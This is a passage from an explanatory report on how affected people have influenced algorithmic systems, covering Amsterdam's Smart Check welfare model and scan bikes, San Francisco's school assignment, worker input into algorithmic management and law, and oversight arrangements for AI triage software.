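City officials chose to equalise the false positive share. They reasoned that an investigation without cause harms people, so each group should carry the same amount of that burden. This choice is defensible, but an honest applicant would probably care more about how often the model flags people who need no investigation. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed none. If the model wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, it would satisfy the city's definition but flag 28% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones (15 ÷ 53 and 15 ÷ 40).

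When groups differ in how many applications need investigating, no useful model can make them equal on all four measures, so somebody has to choose which measures to equalize. The Participation Council could have helped with this value judgement, but neither the investigations nor the city's account mentions it taking part.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For people with a non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to cases where the person had made a serious error and more weight to cases where the person had done nothing wrong. They did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and the model became more unfair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than others.

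### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications over several months. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, told the reporters that she and her colleagues heard about the project only in March of that year, the month officials had planned to start. She felt the elected council was being informed rather than consulted.

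Accounts of the results conflict. The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly went up, while the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed. Its account is better supported because it published the figures it obtained from the city, while the city's summary gives none. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, so the model greatly overestimated how often ordinary applications have problems.

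A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have fixed the bias, which had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city called its analysis of bias inconclusive, which may be compatible with the 22% gap. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, the difference could easily be due to chance.

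Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, although the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city council agreed with his decision the following April. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

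The Participation Council had asked for this outcome 20 months earlier, but it would be a stretch to credit the council with it. The official acted on the pilot's results and on the prospect of criticism from other politicians. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had followed the project for the city, had also just advised him to stop. openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation "crucial" to the development phase and notes that the politicians' concerns reflected the council's, but both groups may simply have noticed the same problem.

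Stopping the model didn't make the screening fair either, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This didn't surprise Van der Vliet, whose group had always considered the old process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the duty to document every small change in a recipient's life. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply, a proposal that was outside the scope of a consultation about Smart Check.

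Amsterdam discontinued the Participation Council in 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), which sets rules for an advisory council on the law that governs welfare, allows up to twelve seats and reserves at least six for clients or representatives of their organisations.

### The scan bikes

Another team in the same city gave residents more say over a bicycle fitted with cameras. Its software recognises objects such as building containers, scaffolding and portable toilets to help the city manage its streets, but the cameras also film passers-by. The city used the project to test a public engagement procedure drawn up by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and a partner organisation.

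The team first surveyed 862 residents in August 2023. About two thirds were positive about the cars that already scan the streets for parking offences, and a majority thought it important to make people and number plates unrecognisable in the images. According to ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025), about 40 of the respondents then joined a focus group, and a panel of 15 took part in several design sessions. The organisers chose both supporters and critics of AI for the panel. Attendance may have been lower at times, since the City of Amsterdam (2024) counts ten residents at the first meeting in February 2024. The city set aside €30,000 for participation and required bidders for the contract to support it.

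In the design sessions, residents compared four options for data, ranging from storing many images to storing only the locations of objects. They also suggested lights, stickers and QR codes to tell passers-by what the bike was for. In July 2024, researchers from a local university took the bike onto the streets and found that many people did not fully understand its function, which supported the panel's concern about information. ECNL reports that the team changed the bike's appearance, its rules for keeping data, and where, when and how often the bike scanned. Neither account includes the team's choice among the four data options, which probably matters more for privacy than the stickers do.

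Some people in the focus group asked whether the city needed scanning at all and wanted to explore less intrusive options. ECNL presents this as a success because the team discussed the question rather than dismissing it as out of scope. ECNL holds that participants should be able to influence whether a technology is built as well as how. But the project went ahead, and neither account describes what answer would have stopped it. The city added a document to its decision procedure that lists residents' hopes and worries for officials, along with what the team is doing in response.

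Both accounts come from organisations with a stake in the project, and neither compares it with a similar project without participation. The changes they list are specific enough to be credible. The claim that participants came to trust the city more is harder to assess, because people who trust the city least are unlikely to keep coming to design sessions for months.

It was also easier for the city to accept the panel's requests here, since nobody loses an income because of a scan bike and the requests left the bike's main purpose intact. ECNL still reports friction within the project, where some felt that engagement was slowing development. The process took months longer than a standard schedule would have allowed.

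### San Francisco's school lottery

San Francisco's school algorithm let every family rank schools for its own child, but families had no say in the rule that turned rankings into places. Its designers had expected that families would only need to rank schools honestly. Economists recommend **strategy-proof** algorithms for this purpose, which means that a family can't get a better result by misstating its preferences. If a family ranks a popular school first and misses out, its chance of getting its second choice is no lower than if it had ranked that second school first.

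*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* tested such assumptions against 13 interviews with parents, 128 online posts by parents who had used the system, and the applications of 4,594 children starting kindergarten in 2017. The researchers found widespread strategic behaviour, along with stress and distrust. A mathematical guarantee does not help much if parents don't know about it or don't believe it. The interviews probably understate the difficulties, because they were all in English and every parent who answered the background questions lived in a household where someone had a bachelor's degree.

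After the school board voted in 2018 to replace the system, the San Francisco Unified School District consulted residents over two years. Its *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* lists 11 meetings of a special committee, 12 community workshops, four online sessions and dozens of other conversations, as well as simulations by Stanford researchers. In December 2020 the board adopted a zone-based policy, which it hoped would make schools more diverse and assignments more predictable.

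SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) announced that the zones would not start in 2026–27 as planned, because of "district circumstances", and that the old system would continue. According to SFUSD, the board voted on 13 October 2026 to replace the lottery with a neighbourhood-based system that would guarantee every family a seat at a school near home and still let them apply to citywide programmes. It planned to work out the details with families over the following months. SFUSD now gives 2028–29 as the starting year, about ten years after the board first voted for change.

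The new direction addresses the complaint that the lottery was unpredictable, but its effect on segregation is less clear. San Francisco's neighbourhoods are segregated, but by 2018 many schools had become more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. Sending children to nearby schools might therefore produce no more segregation than the lottery did. It would also give the African American Parent Advisory Council the access to local schools it had asked for, though no assignment method can create the strong programmes the council wanted there.

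Families' frustration helped persuade an elected board to give up the algorithm, which is more than Amsterdam's welfare recipients achieved directly. Years of workshops also led to a new policy, but the district never put it into practice, and families now face another round of meetings.

### From consultation to ownership

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* offers a scale for comparing cases like these. The researchers drew it from nine traditions, including participatory design, social choice theory and deliberative democracy. It has four modes:

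- **Consult:** people state preferences, for example by ranking options that somebody else has drawn up.
- **Include:** people discuss such options and weigh the arguments for each.
- **Collaborate:** people help to create the options.
- **Own:** people shape the process itself and decide its outcome.

A project can involve residents to different degrees on different questions. Its team might collaborate with residents on a screen layout but never consult them about the project's purpose. The researchers do not claim that every project should aim for ownership.

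They applied the scale to 80 research papers that described participatory work on an AI system, and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them. Most of the projects were at the consulting end of the scale.

| Finding | Papers, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose who took part | 74 |
| Participants gave preferences or values, for instance in surveys or interviews | 68 |
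| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants had input into the model, such as its features, goal or cut-off | 8 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout | 3 |
| Participants could rule out AI as the solution | 0 |

The zero partly results from how the researchers chose papers. They looked for projects that had designed an AI system, so a project that residents had persuaded a city to drop at the start would be unlikely to appear. The other figures are harder to explain this way. In nine out of ten projects, the people consulted had no influence on the part of the system that makes the decisions.

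The interviews suggest that this is mostly due to circumstances, not a lack of goodwill. University researchers needed to publish quickly and had funding for only a few months or years. People in companies had to justify participation in terms of management targets. One interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that two hours was still better than nothing. Another felt bad about starting with the people who were easiest to contact and leaving out those the project was supposed to benefit.

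The review's definitions suggest how to classify the cases above, though it doesn't rate them itself. San Francisco consulted families through its lottery, and the workshops about its replacement at least included them. Smart Check also counts as inclusion, because the Participation Council discussed a plan that the city had already drawn up. The scan bike team collaborated with its panel on the design, though the city still decided whether to have the bike. Residents didn't own the process in any of these cases. The food charity's stakeholders went further in one respect, because their models would have cast the votes, but researchers had set up the procedure.

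In Johnston and colleagues' study of critical-care beds, online workers chose between whole policies and saw the likely consequences of each. This gave them much better information than a ranking of schools gives parents, but it is still consultation by this standard because the researchers had drawn up the policies and no hospital had committed to following the result.

Some affected people cannot take part at all. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor note in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) that projects on child welfare algorithms, which predict which families may need an investigation, often involve social workers, officials and affected parents. They cite a study by Stapleton and colleagues in which including parents led to a fuller understanding of an algorithm's possible failings. Children have at least as much at stake, but a social welfare researcher interviewed for the paper said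 they "don't have any agency" in such projects because the law does not allow them to make decisions. Someone else has to speak for them, and their parents' interests may differ from their own.

### Does limited participation only lend legitimacy?

Critics accuse an organisation of **participation washing** when it consults people superficially and then presents its system as participatory. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review by Corbett and others, which found that many projects tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. ECNL and SocietyInside promote engagement but accept part of this criticism. Their *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) describes current practice as commonly a form of consultation in which participants have no control over the outcome.

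Smart Check provides some evidence for the charge. The city consulted its data protection officer, a commission on personal data and Deloitte, and all three approved, but the Participation Council, which it also consulted, did not. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, still found the consultations encouraging overall. He doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. If officials expect a group to refuse whatever they propose, they learn nothing from its refusal, and asking it mainly serves to complete the list of bodies consulted.

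The public record is also one-sided. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, where citizens can look up the systems that public bodies use, covers Smart Check in an entry titled *Researchworthiness*. The entry lists three advantages (more equal treatment, greater effectiveness and fewer unnecessary checks) and the impact assessments that the city carried out. It does not mention that the representatives of welfare recipients had asked the city to stop. The entry, last changed in September 2025, now marks the system as out of use, but it still lists the three advantages and leaves out the pilot's disappointing results.

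Defenders of limited participation can point to the changes it produced. Smart Check stopped using age, and people could learn more about what the scan bike was doing. These changes benefited the people concerned, and those who refuse to take part until they have full control may get neither control nor such benefits. Objections can also matter later. More than a year before the pilot, the council's letter documented that recipients considered the system discriminatory, which would have made it harder for officials to call the problem unforeseeable.

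Both sides can be right about the same project, since removing age improved the model in the council's view and also made it easier for the city to present the model as fair. Council members seem to have seen this danger, and they used the one power they certainly had by leaving. After that, nobody could claim that welfare recipients supported Smart Check, but the members had no further influence on it, including on how the developers corrected the bias.

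Whether participation is more than a formality depends a good deal on what happens when people say no. ECNL and SocietyInside recommend that organisers state in advance what participants can and cannot change, so people can decide whether taking part is worth their time. They also consider the ability to refuse or dispute part of meaningful engagement. Ajmani and colleagues rank consent above information on their own ladder of participation and put agency, the capacity to shape the outcome, at the top. The Participation Council was well informed and refused, but its refusal had no formal effect.

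A veto would have given force to the council's objection, but 15 people would then have decided a matter that also concerns taxpayers and the rest of the city. A more modest rule would require the elected city council to vote whenever a body representing the affected people advises against a system. In Amsterdam, that vote would have taken place in 2022, before the model scored any live applications. The city council might still have approved the pilot, but its members would have had to answer the objection in public instead of learning about the project a year later.

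## What say have workers had over the algorithms that manage them?

**Algorithmic management** is the use of software to assign, schedule, pay, evaluate or dismiss workers. It is best known from ride-hailing apps, but warehouses, call centres, shops and restaurants use it too. Unlike the members of Amsterdam's Participation Council, who could stop attending when they disliked the city's plans, workers who dislike the software that manages them usually have to keep following its instructions or find another job.

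All of these functions involve ethical choices. If two people want the only free morning shift, scheduling software needs a rule for choosing between the one who is never late and the one who is short of money. An hourly target for items handled in a warehouse sets the same minimum pace for a worker of 60 as for one of 25.

A delivery app also needs a rule about what counts against a courier. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people with a stake in the industry. Workers complained of penalties for things they couldn't control, such as traffic, and others described warehouse targets that made no allowance for flooding or heat. A rule that penalises every late delivery makes the courier bear the consequences of a traffic jam, though the company or the customer could bear them instead. The workers believed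 people made these decisions, although algorithms allocated the work and rated their performance. They were partly right, because people had chosen what the algorithms would reward and penalise.

### What shift workers want and what they think is fair

Min Kyung Lee, who led the food charity study, later adapted its method to work schedules. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) built a web tool and tested it with 25 shift workers recruited through Reddit and Facebook. Eleven worked in fast food, and the average wage was $14.07 an hour. For each worker, the tool built one model of the schedule they wanted and another of how they thought a manager should choose between colleagues when scheduling. The researchers based the models' features on earlier research and on interviews with nine other shift workers and two managers.

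| Model | Features |
|---|---|
| Own schedule | Preferred shift times, total hours, weekdays only, weekdays and weekends, the same days each week, the same number of days each week |
| Fairness between colleagues | Reliability, performance, fewer hours than requested, hours limited by childcare or health, fewer preferred shifts, volunteering for unpopular shifts, seniority |

Workers first marked how important each feature was. They then compared an average of 28 pairs of schedules and 34 pairs of colleagues, choosing which colleague in each pair should get a shift. The software fitted their answers with a logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. Finally, workers saw the learned weights next to the ones they had stated, the model's accuracy, and five options ranked by the model. They then chose which weights to keep.

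The workers agreed much more about fairness than about their own schedules. On fairness, most put reliability and performance first, then colleagues' needs, and gave seniority little weight. In their own schedules, almost every feature mattered most to somebody. Students often wanted weekend shifts, and people with children wanted weekdays. Opinions about tasks varied just as much. Of the 18 people who worked as cashiers, six liked that task best and five liked it least.

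The fairness models predicted 84% of answers correctly, but the schedule models predicted only 56%, not much better than guessing. Even so, 15 of the 25 workers chose the learned schedule weights over the ones they had stated. Lee and colleagues noticed that workers paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to the accuracy score. One participant at the food charity had turned down an accurate model, but accepting an inaccurate one is more worrying, because an employer could schedule a worker badly and truthfully say that the worker had approved the model.

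The researchers suspect that a weighted sum is too simple to capture workers' preferences about schedules. For example, a parent who wants long hours on school days and short ones at weekends could appear not to care about hours.

The comparisons also changed people's minds. One worker had said she cared most about her total hours and about working the same number of days each week, but her answers ranked working only on weekdays first. She agreed with that ranking and planned to tell her manager. Lee and colleagues suggest that shift workers may never have formed such preferences because nobody asks them about anything except their availability. But each worker used the tool only once, so the new preferences may not have lasted, and the researchers recommend repeating the exercise.

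Workers generally gave little weight to colleagues who got fewer hours because of childcare or health problems, and the comparisons lowered this weight further. The researchers think some participants may have found this factor unfamiliar. If the low weight reflects workers' actual views, a scheduling rule that averages those views would do little for colleagues with such problems, who are probably a minority in most workplaces.

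### When several people want the same shift

Lee and colleagues also showed the tool to three fast-food managers, who all made schedules by hand. One kept employees' preferences in a phone note and another in a handwritten file. They welcomed the extra information, and one thought the tool would help junior workers who were nervous about speaking to management. Some workers hoped software would be more dependable than their managers. One said his manager kept scheduling him on days he had told her he wasn't available. Others wanted a person to approve the schedule, and one said she would rather deal with an empathetic human being even if that cost the company more.

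A worker asked what would happen if many people wanted the morning shift and the shop needed only a few. All three managers suggested taking turns. They also preferred satisfying everyone to a similar degree over the highest total satisfaction. For example, they would lean towards a schedule that gives two employees satisfaction scores of 5 and 5 over one that gives them 9 and 3, even though the 9 and 3 schedule has the higher total. One of them added that the fairest way would be to try several schedules and ask the staff.

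The researchers did not test any of these ideas in a workplace, and the tool never set anyone's actual shifts.

### How drivers would redesign their apps

Gig workers often have no manager to talk to. In *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers*, Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2022) worked with 24 drivers, most of whom drove for Uber. Twenty said they relied on the income to meet basic needs. Nineteen took part in focus groups or interviews about how the apps affected them. Then 16 drivers, including 11 from the first stage, each joined one of four design sessions. The researchers presented five situations that earlier participants had complained about, such as an unfair accusation by a passenger. For each, small groups designed a new platform feature, a separate app or a way for drivers to share information.

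Many complaints were about Quests, which are bonuses for completing a set number of rides within a set time. Uber offers different Quests to different drivers without explaining why, and a driver who has picked one can't switch. The drivers were convinced that driving more led to worse offers. One had tested this by staying off an app for a week, and found that better offers followed only some of the time.

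The bonuses are also all or nothing. If a Quest pays $100 for 50 rides, a driver who completes 49 gets no bonus, so one who is exhausted after 45 has a strong reason to keep going. Drivers proposed paying the bonus in steps, letting people switch Quests, and estimating in advance how long each one would take. One wanted a "build your own Quest" menu, where drivers would choose conditions such as airport trips or late-night rides and Uber would set a price based on demand. Another proposed reminding drivers to take breaks and giving those who did priority for the next ride.

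These proposals are practical and take the company's interests into account. A stepped bonus would still encourage people to drive, and Uber would still set the prices on the menu. But Uber was not part of the study and had not promised to consider the results. The proposals show what these drivers would ask for if they could negotiate.

### Tools for examining the company's data

Drivers in the design sessions also wanted to pool their data to investigate the platforms. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this purpose with a union in Colorado. The union had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data, while the union had mostly anecdotes and screenshots.

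The union first wanted to study bonus offers, but drivers would have had to take screenshots within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. An organiser then suggested studying the **take rate**, the share of the passenger's fare that the platform keeps. If a passenger pays $25 and the driver receives $15, the take rate is 40%. Members already suspected it was high because angry passengers had told them how much they had paid for their rides.

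FairFare collects drivers' past trip records and calculates the take rate across them. Over 18 months, it gathered records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers. These records are enough to show how the take rate varies from trip to trip, but 45 volunteers recruited through one union may not be typical of Colorado's drivers. Organisers told the researchers that the tool had helped influence the wording and passage of Colorado Senate Bill 24-75, which requires platforms to disclose more data. The organisers were well placed to know, but they had also helped create the tool, and other factors may have contributed to the bill's passage.

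Other workers have investigated platforms in similar ways. Calacci and colleagues describe a study led by Rideshare Drivers United that analysed 12,000 rides by 55 California drivers and found that they earned $6.20 an hour after expenses. *Gig2Gether* (2025) mentions data probes that helped Uber drivers explore patterns in their work and relate them to their well-being. The paper notes that few such tools fit into gig workers' daily routines, and fewer still cover people who work for several platforms.

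In some ways FairFare gave workers more influence than the two studies that asked about their preferences did. Its users didn't need the company's cooperation and could take their evidence to legislators. The new law made the platforms disclose information, but the platforms still decide what share of each fare to keep.

### Employees who speak for other people

Employees at Kiva, a US non-profit, discussed an algorithm that mainly affects people outside the organisation. Kiva lets members of the public lend $25 or more to borrowers around the world, and its software recommends loans for them to fund. A borrower whose loan appears low in the recommendations may not get the money.

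For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions. Participants first considered search results for a new lender, then considered personalised emails to existing lenders. For each, they listed what mattered for fairness, picked the three most important factors and discussed who would gain or lose.

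The researchers organised the results using **organisational justice**, a theory that psychologists first developed to study how employees judge their employers' decisions. It separates three kinds of justice:

- **Interactional justice** is about whether people are treated and represented respectfully. At Kiva, one employee pointed out that lenders would probably favour a borrower with a large, clear photograph of a smiling face. Kiva could track how the features of photographs affect funding.
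- **Procedural justice** is about how decisions are made. One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets do with stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans deserved their money. A possible indicator is the share of lenders who search for themselves instead of relying on recommendations.
- **Distributive justice** is about who ends up with what. Kiva could compare how often loans are funded across regions and groups of borrowers, and ask people whether they consider the results fair.

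The workshops brought out questions that a single fairness score would have hidden. However, no borrowers or lenders took part. Employees who worked closely with them represented their concerns instead. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that they had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and that involving borrowers in many countries would have raised practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties.

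No borrowers took part, which may have affected the results. One of the indicators participants chose most often was how many lenders become regular users. Several employees argued that having more regular lenders helps borrowers because more loans get funded. That is probably true of borrowers as a whole, but a borrower whose loan the software rarely shows might still prefer the rotating market stalls. One employee acknowledged this conflict, saying that Kiva couldn't win over more lenders without favouring some loans over others.

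The indicators are meant for a dashboard that employees will use to discuss changes to the system. The researchers have yet to build it, so the workshops had not changed the recommendations when the study came out.

### What workers say they want from AI

Recent surveys cover far more jobs than these case studies, but they mostly concern AI that helps workers, not AI that manages them. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, surveyed 202 US workers and 197 developers about 171 tasks. Workers wanted AI systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers said they would emphasise politeness, strictness and imagination. Both groups wanted systems that adapt to the individual.

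Workers associated more creativity, happiness and freedom with the tasks that AI is most likely to take over or speed up. An employer who automates whatever is technically easiest could therefore remove some of the best parts of a job. The gap between workers and developers is harder to interpret, because most of the developers held general software, data or IT jobs and may never design a tool for these workers. Ranjit and colleagues also used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks, but the models' ratings are predictions of what people would say.

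Interviews suggest that workers' needs depend on how much the software decides. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who used AI systems at work. Doctors received suggestions but made the final decision, so they needed explanations that helped them check the software. Bank employees had to tell customers when the software had refused them a loan, so they needed reasons to pass on and alternatives to offer. People whose work the software directed needed ways to examine and challenge its patterns over time.

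The bank employees face what Lee, Lee and Mutlu call accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers have to answer for decisions they no longer control. A better explanation would make conversations with customers easier, but the employees would still have no say in who gets a loan.

### The employer owns the system

The difficulty in all of these studies is that workers can say what they want, but the company decides whether to build it into its software. This is true even if the company adopts a tool like the one for shift workers. Lee and colleagues want scheduling software to account for workers' well-being alongside costs and other constraints, so someone has to decide how much money a point of well-being is worth.

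Suppose a restaurant chain's present schedule costs $10,000 a week and scores 60 for well-being on models fitted to its workers' answers. Another schedule costs $10,300 and scores 75. The software will choose the second only if the chain values a point of well-being at more than $20 (300 ÷ 15). The workers' answers determine the scores, but the chain sets that value. If it chooses $5, nobody's shifts will change, however carefully each worker's model was fitted, and the chain could still tell applicants that its staff helped design the schedule.

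The models could even weaken workers' position. A detailed record of someone's preferences would show, for instance, that they badly need extra hours and will accept late shifts to get them. A manager could use this to help them or to give them every late shift. Drivers in the study by Zhang and colleagues already assumed that platforms used their data against them. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research organisation, raises questions that even a well-meaning employer would have to answer: how such systems can protect people's privacy, how often people should be asked for their preferences again, and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

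Employers do have some reasons to listen. Replacing staff is expensive, and one of the fast-food managers expected people to be happier at work if they got the shifts they wanted. These reasons may be enough when a better schedule costs little. They are much less likely to persuade a platform to keep a smaller share of each fare, because the company would lose whatever the drivers gained.

### What the law adds

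Legal rights can reduce this dependence on the employer's goodwill, but most of them still let the employer set the algorithm's rules. Suppose scheduling software deducts points whenever an employee arrives late, so a woman whose bus is often late keeps losing the shifts she wants.

| Right | What it could do for her | Who sets the penalty for lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She learns that lateness is costing her the shifts | The employer |
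| Consultation | Her representatives argue for a smaller penalty before the system starts | The employer |
| Human review | A person reconsiders a decision that went against her | The employer |
| Co-determination | Her representatives can refuse to agree to the system until the penalty changes | The employer and the representatives together |

European Union member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, into national law. Platforms will have to tell workers about their automated systems, including the main factors in a decision and their relative importance. They will also have to inform and consult workers' representatives about plans to introduce such systems or change them substantially. Workers will be able to ask for an explanation of important decisions and for a person to review them, and only a person may decide to suspend or close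 an account.

Unlike the drivers who were guessing about Quests, a driver with these rights could find out how heavily cancelled rides count against her, but the rights would not let her change that weight. The directive also covers only digital labour platforms, so it does not apply to a supermarket that schedules its staff with software.

Workers also need a way to enforce a right to information. European data protection law already lets them request the data a company holds about them. According to Calacci and colleagues, the London group Worker Info Exchange tried to collect this data for many platform workers, but the platforms did not comply and the workers had little legal recourse.

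California's law of September 2026 restricts firing decisions made by AI alone, which come at the very end of the process. A manager who has to confirm a dismissal may still be looking at a score that penalises traffic delays, and workers still have no say in what goes into that score. Rajasthan, Karnataka and several other Indian states have passed or proposed laws that give platforms duties concerning their algorithms, complaints and the termination of work. Kumar and Narayanan recommend adding a legal right to an explanation and a human review. They also want workers to help create and audit platform features, but they address that recommendation to the companies.

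German works councils, which employees elect, come closest to having a right to set the rule. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement on when the working day starts and ends, how hours are spread over the week, and the use of technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision, whereas the Swedish act of 1977 left the final decision to the employer.

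A council's power has limits. Many German workplaces have no works council, and self-employed drivers can't elect one. A council also represents the whole workforce, who might care as little about colleagues with childcare problems as the shift workers in the study did. And it has to know what to ask for. Scandinavian unions found this difficult when they negotiated over computer systems in the 1970s.

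Preference tools could help with that last problem. A council that had built models with its members could say how many would give up hours for a regular schedule, and could bargain over how much weight the software gives to well-being. None of the studies described here combined such a tool with a legal right to withhold agreement.

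## What can a person do at the moment the system decides?

A works council can bargain over a scheduling rule for months, but a doctor checking a computer's recommendation for one patient may have less than a minute. By then, someone has already set the rule behind the recommendation. The way the designers have divided the work between people and software determines what the doctor can still change.

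### Four ways to divide a triage decision

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left during a pandemic, and two patients arrive who both need it. One doctor is on duty, and triage software has data on each patient's symptoms, age and general fitness.

If the software only gives **advice**, it estimates each patient's chances and recommends who should get the bed. The doctor considers the recommendation and assigns the bed. Nothing happens until the doctor acts, so everyone else in the waiting room waits longer.

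With a **veto**, the software assigns the bed itself unless the doctor stops it within, say, 30 seconds. This is much faster, but a doctor who is busy with another patient approves the decision by default.

With **referral**, the software handles the clear cases, such as a patient with a mild cough, and leaves the hard ones, such as who gets the last bed, to the doctor. This lets the doctor spend time on the hardest decisions. But if the software mistakes a hard case for a clear one, the doctor may never look at it.

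With **preset values**, the doctor answers questions before the shift, such as whether parents of young children should have priority. The software then applies the answers to every patient. The doctor can watch but change the answers only for the next shift.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding whether to intervene, and intervening. It also distinguishes correcting one output from taking wider action. In its radiology example, a radiologist overrides a wrong result for one patient, while a governance committee can limit the software to certain groups of patients. A triage doctor who sees the same mistake every night needs a way to report it to such a committee.

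Hospitals can mix these arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the type of oversight to the stakes, with a person approving each decision about vulnerable people and only monitoring the rest. Each arrangement has a weakness. People rubber-stamp decisions when they have too many to approve, become less vigilant when they monitor a system, and notice harm to individuals late when they review only overall results.

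Designers can describe such arrangements with **team design patterns**, which use text and diagrams to set out reusable ways of dividing work. The idea comes from architecture. Van Stijn (2021) explains in *Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems* that upstairs bathrooms differ from house to house, but all need a sufficient foundation, piping and safe electricity. Van Stijn drew up patterns for a digital assistant in diabetes care, covering how to reduce bias in its models and share patients' data. In a survey, researchers from several disciplines found the patterns usable. Such patterns are useful when engineers and doctors have to agree on who does what, but the survey doesn't show that teams following them make better decisions.

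### What seven health professionals experienced

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) tested three of the arrangements in a simulated emergency unit. Their seven participants were health professionals in the Netherlands, four of whom had done triage as volunteers. Participants could send each patient to intensive care, a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients who waited got worse. The participants first triaged 16 fictional patients alone, then did further rounds with advice, with referral and with preset values, in that order. One missed the referral round because of technical problems.

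In the referral and preset-values rounds, the software gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. Participants had said in a questionnaire whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect priority. Each priority they chose added 0.25 points for patients who fitted it and subtracted 0.25 for patients who didn't. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, and a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward.

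These small adjustments could reverse the medical order. Suppose a participant gave priority to people under 60, medical staff and people with children. A 70-year-old clerk with severe symptoms and no children scores 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and goes to the ward. A 40-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms scores 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 and goes to intensive care. Participants were asked which patients should have priority but not how much that priority should count, so someone who only wanted to break ties could have set this rule by accident.

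The referral software treated a case as a moral decision, and passed it to the participant, only when two patients had the same score and only one bed was free. If two patients were equally ill but only one had children, a participant's preference for parents would give them different scores, so the participant would not be asked to choose. Deciding which cases are morally sensitive is itself a value judgement, and here it was left to the scoring formula.

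| | Advice | Referral | Preset values |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the participant could do | Make every decision | Decide referred cases and take others back | Watch and ask for explanations |
| Sense of control | High | Some | None |
| Felt responsible for patients (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.16 | Lowest, no figure given |
| Use of explanations | Little time to read them | Mostly ignored | Watching taught them more |

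Five of the seven participants ranked advice first. Six liked preset values least, and the seventh would have accepted them only with the power to overrule the software. The study did not include a simple veto, but these answers suggest that one would have made the participants more comfortable.

Referral sped up the work, and participants valued being able to take patients back. But most found it hard to keep track of what was happening, because they could no longer use any bed the software filled. Some tried to monitor every patient, including those they had left to the software, which cancelled much of the benefit. One participant left patients with the software so that those patients would get care sooner.

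Time pressure also kept people from reading the explanations. A participant in the preset-values round said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Participants valued the explanations afterwards. Those who asked for one usually did so because the software had disagreed with them.

Participants' sense of control did not reflect how much influence they had. With preset values, their own answers contributed to the software's scores, but none of them felt that this gave them control. They felt fully in charge when they received advice, yet many took a conflicting recommendation as a sign to change their minds. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", although the advice came from ten people with no medical expertise who had judged the patients without any limit on beds.

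The study had seven participants, too few to show how common these reactions are. They all completed the rounds in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the last one. The study also recorded how participants felt about their control but not whether their decisions followed the medical guidelines. Van der Waa and colleagues treat these as separate parts of meaningful human control and recommend measuring both.

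### Why reviewers defer

Even experts can abandon a correct answer when an AI system gives them a wrong one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

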